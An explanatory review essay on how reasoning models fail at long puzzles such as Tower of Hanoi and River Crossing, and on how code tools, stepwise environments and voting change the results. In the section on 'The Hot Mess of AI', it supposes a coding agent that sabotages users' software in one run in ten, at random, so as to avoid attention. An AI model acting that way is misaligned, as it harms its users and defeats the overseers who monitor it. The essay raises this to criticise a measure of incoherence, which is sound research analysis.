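The reason is that whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, so everyone is in complete pairs. A three-seat boat can carry only one complete pair. At most three agents can make the first crossing by agents, so at most three pairs are then on the far bank. Someone has to bring the boat back. Either all the agents return, which undoes the progress, or one pair returns, which leaves at most two pairs across. After that, each trip out adds a pair and each trip back removes one, so the only way to finish is for all the remaining agents to cross together. This is possible with five pairs, because there can be as few as three agents left, but with six pairs there are at least four and the boat holds only three.

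A model that correctly answered "this is impossible" would have scored zero on these cases. The revised paper drops them, though it calls them only "less suitable" for testing planning, because a boat with four seats would change the structure of the puzzle. Dropping them does little to weaken Apple's case, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle has a solution.

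### Where the first errors come

Apple's best reply to the point about output limits is that the models make their first errors long before they reach those limits, so a full context window can't explain those errors. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both figures). With ten disks, it came at about move 100 of 1,023.

However, slips that accumulate at a steady rate can explain early first errors. Suppose half of all eight-disk replies contain an error by move 50. If the error rate is steady, the share of replies without an error halves every 50 moves, so accuracy is 98.6% per move and only about 3% of replies would reach move 255 without a mistake.

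But at the same error rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 65% of the time, and Claude almost always solved it. The chance of a slip on each move must have been higher with eight disks than with five.

*The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that Claude sometimes went wrong sooner on larger puzzles. It made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, the number of disks would not affect where the first error was likely to fall. The strength of this evidence against a steady error rate depends on whether the two figures are averages or describe individual replies. If they are averages over 25 replies each, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. If they describe individual replies, a gap this large would be quite ordinary.

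Overall, the slip rate probably rose with the number of disks. This is a finding about these models, since longer answers alone would produce more slips but not a higher rate. The cause is unknown, but a model might lose track of a larger board, or it might take less care when it predicts that the list of moves will be very long.

Critics also suggested that the slips came from random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually draws one at random, so in a long answer it will occasionally draw a bad one. At "temperature zero" it always takes the most probable token. Apple's researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 this way, and it collapsed slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World it failed with four blocks, where sampling had given 44.1% accuracy.

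This is weaker evidence than it looks. At temperature zero a model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, and each number of disks has only one starting position, so the test in effect produced one answer per size. R1 failed at eight disks in about 82% of its sampled replies, so a single failure there is unsurprising. Temperature zero also doesn't eliminate slips. If the model's most probable next move is wrong at one point in a hundred, it will still go wrong in a long solution.

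### The supplied algorithm

Apple's researchers also added pseudocode (a program written in plain language) for solving the puzzle to the prompt, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, because carrying out a known procedure should take less work than discovering one. They concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps as well as finding solutions.

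One critic argued that the recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi is so well known that the models had probably memorised it. Giving a model a solution it has already memorised won't reduce its slips, so the accumulating-slips account predicts this result. The result still supports the claim that execution was the weak point, at least for answers written out in a single pass.

*The Illusion of Thinking* replies that the models gained nothing from being given pseudocode in Checker Jumping either, where they are less likely to have memorised the method. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode gives a different kind of help. It is a search procedure that tells the solver to try every legal move and back up after reaching a dead end. A model that follows it still has to find the solution by trial and error and keep track of its abandoned attempts. The result therefore can't show that the models fail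 when they "only" have to execute a solution. A fairer test would have supplied a rule that gives the correct move at each step.

### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) repeated the general design with stronger models. It used nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of Apple's four. The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model received one prompt with the rules and the required output format, and a program checked the answer. The paper doesn't describe giving the models any tools, although its discussion suggests that external solvers might help.

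Accuracy again fell as the puzzles grew, most steeply between the third and fourth of five or six difficulty levels. The newer models got further. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 gave no usable answer in nearly half of its attempts. The models' ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube level, and only DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the fourth Tower of Hanoi level.

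Utsho and colleagues interpret the steep fall as a sign of "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies". They expect a model that carries out a real algorithm to get worse gradually, and a model that matches patterns to fail abruptly. But the formula their paper gives for Tower of Hanoi, $p^L$, produces an abrupt fall even when accuracy per move is constant. A program that runs a real algorithm with a small random fault would also fail abruptly.

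Their definition of a threshold doesn't help to separate the two cases. They place it where accuracy falls fastest as difficulty rises:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the difficulty and $\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)$ is the success rate. Almost any declining curve, even a gentle one, has a steepest point, and its location depends on how the researchers spaced their difficulty levels. They described level 5 in advance as "beyond typical LRM capacity". They meant level 1 to check that a model understood the rules, but four of the six models failed Sudoku at that level.

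Utsho and colleagues set the token budget high enough to avoid cutting off answers at the lower levels but did not raise it for the higher ones. They labeled any reply without a complete, readable solution within the budget a "collapse", so some of the replies they counted may have been cut short.

The study is still useful evidence that reasoning models released after Apple's study also failed on large enough puzzles when they had to write the whole answer unaided. It gives less support to the idea of a fundamental barrier, because newer models solved much larger versions of several puzzles before failing, and the results don't show where that improvement will stop.

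### How "The Hot Mess of AI" measures incoherence

Hägele and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. Systematic failure could mean that an AI system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Inconsistent failure looks more like an industrial accident. To tell them apart, the researchers ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

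$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions $q_i$,

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

The measure is easiest to follow in the study's programming task, where each test of the model's code either passes or fails. If a test passes in a fraction $s$ of the runs, then

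$$\text{error} = 1-s, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-s)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = s(1-s).$$

For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore $s$. A test that the model always fails scores 0, and a test that it passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. Over many tests, the measure is roughly the chance that the model would pass a failed test on another run, so retrying often helps when incoherence is high.

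For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version based on the probabilities a model gives each option. They report similar patterns with another standard version.

### Which of the tasks involved tools or several steps

Hägele and colleagues write about models "reasoning and taking actions", but most of their tasks called for a single answer.

| Task | Models | How a run worked | Tools |
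|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | One answer to one prompt | None described |
| MMLU, general-knowledge questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | One answer to one prompt | None described |
| Questions about AI safety, such as willingness to be shut down | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | One answer to one prompt | None described |
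| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | Up to 250 messages or one hour | A command line |
| Imitating an optimiser | Small models trained for the purpose | 2,048 numerical steps | None |

SWE-bench is the only task in which a general-purpose model could act, see the result and act again. Its scaffold provided little more than a command line. Even there, Claude Sonnet 4 had tools but no interleaved thinking, because the testing software allowed reasoning only before the first action.

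In the optimiser task, a small model predicts the next step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then software takes the step and gives the model its new position. The task has multiple steps, but the models used have between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, handle only numbers and do no written reasoning. The paper also reports an earlier survey that tested no models and instead recorded the opinions of 11 people, who ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence.

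### What longer reasoning did

Across these tasks, errors were more inconsistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could simply reflect difficulty, since models reason longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer runs were considerably more inconsistent, even though accuracy was about the same. The result was similar on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

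This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning *causes* inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. In a test closer to an experiment, the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA. Accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If anything, this is the opposite of what a reader might expect from the headline finding.

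The time and message limits may also have contributed on SWE-bench. When a run reached a limit, the researchers scored it as though the model had changed nothing. Long runs are more likely to reach a limit, and if some finish and others don't, their scores will vary for a reason that has little to do with the model's reasoning.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they became less consistent or stayed the same, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not. In the optimiser task, both bias and variance fell as models grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

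The number of attempts mattered a great deal. For o4-mini on GPQA, the researchers collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias alone, as theory predicts. If $B$ is the squared bias and $V$ is the variance of a single answer, then

$$\text{error-incoherence with } E \text{ answers} = \frac{V/E}{B+V/E} = \frac{V}{V+EB}.$$

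For a model with equal bias and variance, incoherence would fall from 0.5 with one answer to about 0.03 with 32 averaged answers. The same model can thus look like a hot mess or a consistent system, depending on how many answers are averaged. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't go back and start again. That is true of sending an email, but less true of much programming work, where an agent can undo a change or try several fixes on separate copies.

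They also suggest that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. Feedback from tools might do so, but in the SWE-bench runs, errors were still more inconsistent in longer runs even with feedback from a command line. The feedback may have weakened this link, but nobody ran the same tasks without it for comparison. The finding about longer reasoning therefore applies fairly well to single answers from these models and to coding runs in one minimal scaffold. It is much less certain for agents that reason after every result, check their work and undo their mistakes.

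### Inconsistent results and stable goals

The broadest claim in *The Hot Mess of AI* is a prediction that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent and will not reflect pursuit of any stable goal. The experiments do not establish this, because they measure whether outcomes vary, and a system with a stable goal can also produce varied outcomes.

A coding agent that wants to sabotage its users' software might do so in one run out of ten, chosen at random to avoid attention. The affected tests would then pass 90% of the time, so its error-incoherence would be 0.9. By this measure the agent's errors are highly incoherent, even though it followed a plan throughout. A model with no goals that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time scores 0. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look at what the errors have in common and who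 or what they benefit.

The choice of tasks also matters. A science question has a correct answer, and a model has little reason to aim for a different one. Hägele and colleagues don't believe the training objectives for their tasks were meaningfully misspecified, that is, different from what the developers intended. Where objectives are badly specified, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. This is a substantial qualification, since a badly specified objective is one of the main ways a system could end up with the wrong goal. The safety questions are closer to the subject, but they record how a model describes itself in a single answer, not what it does.

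Error-incoherence is also a proportion, but the danger from systematic failure depends on the absolute amount of bias. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20, half of it from bias, and a more capable model has an error of 0.02, a tenth of it from bias. The systematic part has fallen from 0.10 to 0.002, but it could still do more harm than before if people trust the second model with far more decisions, or with more dangerous ones.

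## Experiments that give the same models tools

Apple's researchers deliberately left tools out of their puzzle tests. Other researchers have since run the same puzzles with tools, and some have built new tasks to compare models with and without them. The most informative experiments keep the model and task the same and change only the tools.

### Apple's puzzles with a Python interpreter

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave Apple's four puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and to their ordinary counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. In the main tool condition, the model wrote a Python program, an interpreter ran it, and the output counted as the answer. The model didn't see the output, so it couldn't repair a faulty program.

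The table gives the number of successes in five runs. With the interpreter, each model had the same score at all six sizes.

| Puzzle | Model | No tools, sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | With interpreter, every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-V3 | 5, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| | Qwen 3 | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| | Qwen 3 Thinking | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
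| Checker Jumping | All four | 0 at every size | 0 |
| River Crossing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| | The other three | 0 at every size | 0 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-V3 | 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| | Qwen 3 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| | Qwen 3 Thinking | 5, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

When the models could use code, accuracy on Tower of Hanoi no longer collapsed, for ordinary models as well as reasoning models. The nine-disk puzzle gives the fairest comparison because its 511 moves take about 5,000 tokens, which fits within even DeepSeek-V3's output limit of 8,000. No model solved it directly, but all four solved it every time with code. The 13-disk solution would take about 82,000 tokens, more than any of the models could write, so the direct runs were bound to fail.

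The scores may be identical across sizes because the researchers ran the same five programs at every size. If so, each score in the right-hand column is based on five programs, and the larger puzzles add little evidence.

The River Crossing result has a more serious problem. Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat size, but the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless scored four out of five with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Perhaps the researchers used a bigger boat than they reported, or their checker accepted invalid answers. Until this is explained, R1's improvement on the solvable sizes is also in doubt.

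Code didn't improve the models' results on Checker Jumping at all, and Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach. That conclusion is surprising for the smallest case, in which three red checkers, three blue checkers and a gap can be arranged in only 140 ways. A program that tries every possibility would finish almost instantly. The models could have failed all twenty attempts because they misunderstood the rules, or because their programs printed moves in a format the grader rejected. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

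In Blocks World, the interpreter made the ordinary models worse on the smallest puzzle. DeepSeek-V3 fell from four successes to one, and Qwen 3 from five to two. Writing a correct general program is harder than rearranging three blocks, so a model that can rearrange the blocks may still fail to write the program. Both reasoning models wrote working programs every time.

Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models with tools "consistently outperform" ordinary ones. They tested two pairs of models on four puzzles with an interpreter, which gives eight comparisons. The reasoning model did better in three, and the other five were ties in which both models were perfect or both scored zero.

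In the scratchpad condition, a model could spread its answer over up to five calls, each of which received the puzzle and the model's notes from the previous call. No model solved Tower of Hanoi with more than seven disks this way, but on Blocks World DeepSeek-R1 went from no successes to three with seven blocks and four with nine or eleven. In another condition, the model wrote pseudocode and then worked through it itself, without an interpreter. No model solved the nine-disk puzzle this way, so the benefit on Tower of Hanoi came from running the program outside the model.

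### The "agentic gap" commentary

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three Pfizer employees, make a broader argument from much less data in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They say the models Apple tested reasoned soundly but failed to carry out a solution through a restrictive interface, a difference they call an "agentic gap". Their own evidence consists of three ChatGPT conversations about River Crossing: one with o4-mini without tools, one with o4-mini using Python, and one with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, also using Python.

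Without tools, o4-mini failed every nontrivial case, including five pairs with a three-seat boat. It sometimes labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both models solved the five-pair puzzle, usually by writing a program that searched all possible crossings.

The models differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. GPT-4o decided that a full search would take too long, guessed a pattern and used Python to produce an invalid solution from it. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found that it failed, switched to another method and checked that one before answering. This illustrates why it matters whether a model can reason about a tool's output. Khan and colleagues go further and describe a "hierarchy" in which reasoning models can revise their own strategies and ordinary models can't. One conversation per model is too little evidence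 for that claim, since a second attempt might have had a different result.

The 20-pair puzzle is also easier than it looks. A four-seat boat can carry two pairs across and bring one pair back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 37 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions of River Crossing, ten times each. They describe no tools in their setup. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of crossings work. The Pfizer commentary's best evidence for tools is therefore the five-pair puzzle, which was tested in one conversation without tools and two with them.

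### A task with no memorised answer

A model that prints the program for Tower of Hanoi may only be reciting it from memory. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoid this by generating a new random problem for every trial. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

In their task, the model has to work out a hidden rule from examples. The rule takes a row of zeros and ones and returns a single 0 or 1. It is a sum of terms over GF(2), the arithmetic in which $1+1=0$, so the answer is 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1. Each term has its own on/off switch $a_j$ and depends on three of the row's 12 data bits $v_1,\dots,v_{12}$:

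$$f(a,v) = a_1M_1(v) \oplus a_2M_2(v) \oplus \cdots \oplus a_nM_n(v).$$

$M_j(v)$ is 1 when all three of term $j$'s data bits are 1, and $\oplus$ is addition in GF(2). The model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 new rows with their answers. It must name the three data bits in term $g+1$. The number of known terms, $g$, is the *depth* of the problem.

A smaller version with four data bits and two bits per term shows how to solve it. Suppose the first term uses bits 1 and 2, the second uses bits 2 and 3, and the third is unknown. There are two rows:

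- Row A has switches 1 and 3 on, data bits 1110 and the answer 0. The first term equals 1, so the unknown term must also equal 1 to bring the sum to 0. Its two bits are therefore among bits 1, 2 and 3.
- Row B has all three switches on, data bits 1011 and the answer 1. Both known terms equal 0, so the unknown term equals 1 and its bits are among 1, 3 and 4.

Only bits 1 and 3 fit both rows. A solver who ignored the known terms would have wrongly concluded from row A's answer of 0 that the unknown term was 0.

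Koplow and colleagues designed the rows to block shortcuts. They draw each term independently, so the known terms contain no hint about the next one. They also fix the number of ones among the data bits so that each term equals 1 about half the time; with 12 bits, that means ten ones and two zeros. Finally, they turn the known terms' switches on and off at random. In a row with $m$ of these switches on, someone who doesn't use the known terms can guess the next term's value with an advantage over chance of only

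$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|1-2\rho|^m,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a term equals 1. Here $\rho = 120/220 \approx 0.55$, so the advantage is already below one in a million with $m=6$, and a row at depth 15 has seven or eight switches on, on average.

This formula treats each row separately, so it might miss information that the rows provide only in combination. The researchers therefore simulated solvers that had only the known terms, only the new rows, or only part of the information. From depth 31 on, none could do the task, while a solver with all the information still succeeded.

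*Next-step accuracy* is the share of trials in which the model names exactly the right three bits. There are 220 ways to choose three bits from 12, so guessing succeeds about 0.5% of the time. The known terms are always correct, even if the model could never have found them itself, so the researchers can test depth 255 without a model first completing the 255 earlier steps.

### Results from depth 15 to depth 255

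Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without the companies' own code-execution tools. They drew the problems for both conditions from the same pool.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
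| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's runs with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. If they count as failures, its score at that depth is 88%. There were few trials at depth 15 and none between depths 15 and 127, so the study doesn't show where accuracy without tools starts to fall.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a result from one configuration can fail to hold in another. Without tools, both models were close to guessing at depth 255. Code execution improved Sol's result by 7.7 on the log-odds scale, or by 6.6 with the server errors counted as failures. In the leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, differences between agent scaffolds had a standard deviation of only 0.79. Studies that compare agent scaffolds can therefore greatly understate how much a model's score changes when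 it gains tools.

The gains were less uniform in small models. Koplow and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen3 at depths from 0 to 31. The models had 4 billion or 30 billion parameters, each with or without a reasoning phase. Without tools, all four were near chance by depth 31. With a Python interpreter and up to ten rounds of running and revising code, the larger reasoning model was nearly perfect at the greater depths and the smaller one stayed highly accurate. The versions without a reasoning phase also improved, but their accuracy still declined with depth. Elsewhere, the paper states that with tools the error rate was "essentially independent of depth" for all four models, which is hard to reconcile with that decline.

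### What made the difference

Writing a program might lead a model to a better method, the extra turns might give it time to notice mistakes, or the interpreter might just do the arithmetic for it. Koplow and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with a further test on the two small reasoning models. After a model had used code successfully at depth 31, they left its program and the output in the conversation, told it that it could no longer run code, and gave it the rows for the next step. The model could answer and revise its answer three times.

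Both models did no better than chance. The smaller one got 0.2% right at first and 0% after its revisions, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%. They had a working program and time to reconsider, but they could not carry out the program themselves. This matches Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't prevent accuracy from collapsing on Tower of Hanoi. But the researchers tested only these small models, so the result doesn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8 could get more from a program they can't run.

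At depth 127, the larger model often needed to run its code only once, while the smaller one needed several rounds of feedback to fix its program. At depth 31, using code raised average token use by at most about 35%, and the larger models often used fewer tokens with code than without it.

Koplow and colleagues interpret the results as a collapse in reasoning with "compositional depth". But a model at depth 255 receives the 255 terms ready-made and can evaluate them in any order, so it doesn't need to make a chain of 255 inferences that each depend on the last. The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. About half the switches are on in each row, so all 32 rows together require evaluating roughly 4,080 terms. A model that got 99.9% of these right would have a 1.7% chance of making no errors. At depth 15 there are about 240 terms, and the chance is 79%. These figures are rough, because two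 errors in the same row cancel out and a good solver doesn't need every row. But they are close enough to the scores without tools to suggest that errors accumulate here much as they do over a long list of Hanoi moves.

High next-step accuracy also doesn't mean a model could reconstruct the whole rule. At 98% accuracy per step, it would complete 255 steps in a row less than 1% of the time, unless it checked its answers along the way.

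### Three ways to avoid writing one long answer

A program takes nearly all the moves off the model's hands. Other configurations leave every move to the model and change the conditions under which it chooses them. For Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the division of labour looks like this:

| Configuration | What the model has to produce | What keeps track of the board | What can catch a bad move |
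|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One list of 255 moves | The model's own text | The model, if it rereads its work |
| Code execution | A short program | The interpreter | The program's output, if the model sees it |
| Stepwise environment | At least 255 separate choices | The environment | The environment, for illegal moves only |
| Decomposition with voting | Each of the 255 moves, several times over | The model, one update per call | Disagreement between repeated answers |

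A model that writes a solver makes one plan, which is as long for eight disks as for 20, while a model that chooses each move has to be right hundreds or thousands of times. We should therefore expect the two methods to produce different results, even though researchers describe both as giving the model tools or making it an agent.

### A million moves by voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning phase, and gave it no code interpreter. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current board and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting board, which software then passed to a new call.

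One bad move would spoil everything after it, so the software asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

If $p=0.999$, which is about what Meyerson and colleagues measured, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. Voting with $k=2$ raises it to about 35%, and $k=3$ raises it to 99.9%. They used $k=3$, and their one full run had no errors.

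Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Very long or badly formatted replies were often wrong, so the software discarded them and generated new ones. This reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

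In Apple's tests, the rate of slips probably rose with the number of disks, but the results left open why. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed steady as they added disks, in models including o3-mini, which Apple had also tested. Adding disks therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause more slips when every move starts with a clean context. The growing transcript in a single-pass answer is a more likely cause, though Meyerson and colleagues also gave their models a strategy, which Apple did in only some of its tests.

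That strategy limits what the result can show. The researchers planned the solution and divided it into steps, so the model only had to follow instructions. They distinguish "insights" from "execution" and claim success only at execution. They also note that the method only works on tasks that someone can break into small steps, which may exclude some important problems. Still, an ordinary model completed a million moves without tools. Anyone who cites Apple's results to argue that language models can't execute long procedures therefore has to limit the claim to procedures executed in one continuous answer.

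### Choosing each move and still failing

Taking one move at a time doesn't prevent collapse on its own. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 with a Tower of Hanoi simulator. The model moved one disk per tool call and had its full move history. The simulator blocked illegal moves and returned the new board after each move. If models failed in a single pass mainly because they lost track of the board, this setup should have helped a lot.

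Performance collapsed with fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution. The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position they had already visited, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

The simulator's feedback was of limited use in Tower of Hanoi. It showed the model where the disks were and rejected illegal moves, but it did not indicate whether a legal move brought the model closer to the goal. Eight disks can be arranged in 6,561 ways, most of which allow three legal moves. The goal can be reached from every arrangement, so the model could recover from any mistake, but without a plan it could also keep moving indefinitely without reaching the goal. The prompt's "solution strategy" was only to keep making moves until the goal was reached.

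In this experiment, neither model used a reasoning phase in the simulator; the researchers tested the reasoning versions only in a single pass. They ran each case once, on one puzzle. Even so, the paper concludes that "apparent reasoning ability" in these systems is largely a matter of following likely patterns, and suggests that something similar may happen in reasoning models. Researchers can draw conclusions that are too broad even when they give a model tools.

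Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, for a few moves at a time, and started each new request from the position that the previous one had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten. The short requests removed any problem with output limits, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory, they struggled from four disks on. Most of these joint attempts contained no illegal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

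Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks, while the much weaker gpt-4.1-mini solved 20. The strategy in each of gpt-4.1-mini's prompts is a more likely reason for this than voting. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve eight disks 77% of the time without voting. A model that starts in the middle of a puzzle without a strategy, however, has to work out afresh which part of the solution it has reached. But the two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of moves per request, so the comparison can't establish the cause. A better test would run one model in the same simulator with and without the strategy. Asking for the resulting board along with each move, as *LEAD* does, would also help researchers tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board.

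### Higher scores and weaker arguments

A program can fully check the answer to a puzzle, but mathematics problems often call for an argument as well as an answer, and a tool can improve one while harming the other. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. They then had GPT-5 choose which of a model's two solutions to each problem had fewer reasoning errors. They limited their analysis of reasoning to problems with correct final answers.

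| Model | Correct, no tools | Correct, with code | Comparisons won by the solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with code, but the judge preferred the solutions without code in 52.4% of comparisons. Solutions with code also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% against 46.2%). In a typical case, a model was supposed to prove that some value was the minimum, but it used a program to try many values and reported the smallest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia". They checked by hand the solutions that their measures had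 marked as high-risk and found this myopia in about 55% of them.

The averages hide large differences between models. Two of the seven, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, account for over 80% of the total gain in accuracy, and only their solutions with code won more often than they lost. The judge found no sign that these two models' reasoning got worse as their answers improved. Tools also changed the gaps between models, which is another model–scaffold interaction. Without code, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked equally good, but with it o4-mini was almost 19 points ahead.

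The evidence that reasoning got worse is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Another measure used a small model trained to score each step of a solution. When the seven models worked without tools, it gave GPT-5 the lowest scores, although GPT-5 solved by far the most problems. The researchers acknowledge that such scorers handle long chains of reasoning poorly. The gap in reasoning quality also widened as models made more tool calls, but models may make more calls on problems where a proof is harder to find.

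Some of the effect may come from how developers train models to use tools. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained a model to treat the interpreter's output as support for an argument instead of a replacement for one. Its reasoning improved, and its accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with ordinary tool use and 3.0 points higher than without tools.

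## Whether a test without tools isolates reasoning

A code interpreter can raise a model's score by doing the work that a researcher wanted to observe. Apple's researchers left tools out of their puzzle tests for this reason, and they defend the decision in an appendix to the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to assess how well models understand a problem, explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps, which a correct final answer alone would not show.

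The researchers give three arguments for testing without tools. First, the programs that solve these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so producing one is not evidence that a model can work through the puzzle. Second, a model could use tools effectively without understanding the problem. Third, a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps by itself can hardly write complex code or coordinate several tools on harder problems. The researchers do accept that tools become valuable when no ready-made program exists and the model has to develop one.

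### Programs that a model could recite

Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise. With an interpreter, all four models that Song, Yue and Zhang tested solved it every time. A test that every model passes can't show which ones reason well, so Apple's argument is sound for this puzzle.

It is weaker for Blocks World, where only the two reasoning models wrote working programs reliably. Leaving tools out doesn't prevent recitation either, because a model can recite both moves and programs.

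Changing the problem is a better safeguard. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose counting an answer as an attempt at a task only if it changes when the problem changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct sum, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

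For Tower of Hanoi, a researcher could forbid direct moves between the two outer pegs. The shortest solution then takes $3^n-1$ moves instead of $2^n-1$, and the standard program breaks the new rule by its second move. A model that only recites will fail. (This variant is in textbooks too, so a less familiar change would make a stricter test.)

A model can't have stored the answers to randomly generated problems, such as those in Koplow, Galanti and Poggio's hidden-rule task. It may well know a general method for such problems, but it still has to recognise that the method applies and write a program for the particular problem. That comes close to the exception that Apple's researchers accept.

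### Whether good tool use requires good unaided reasoning

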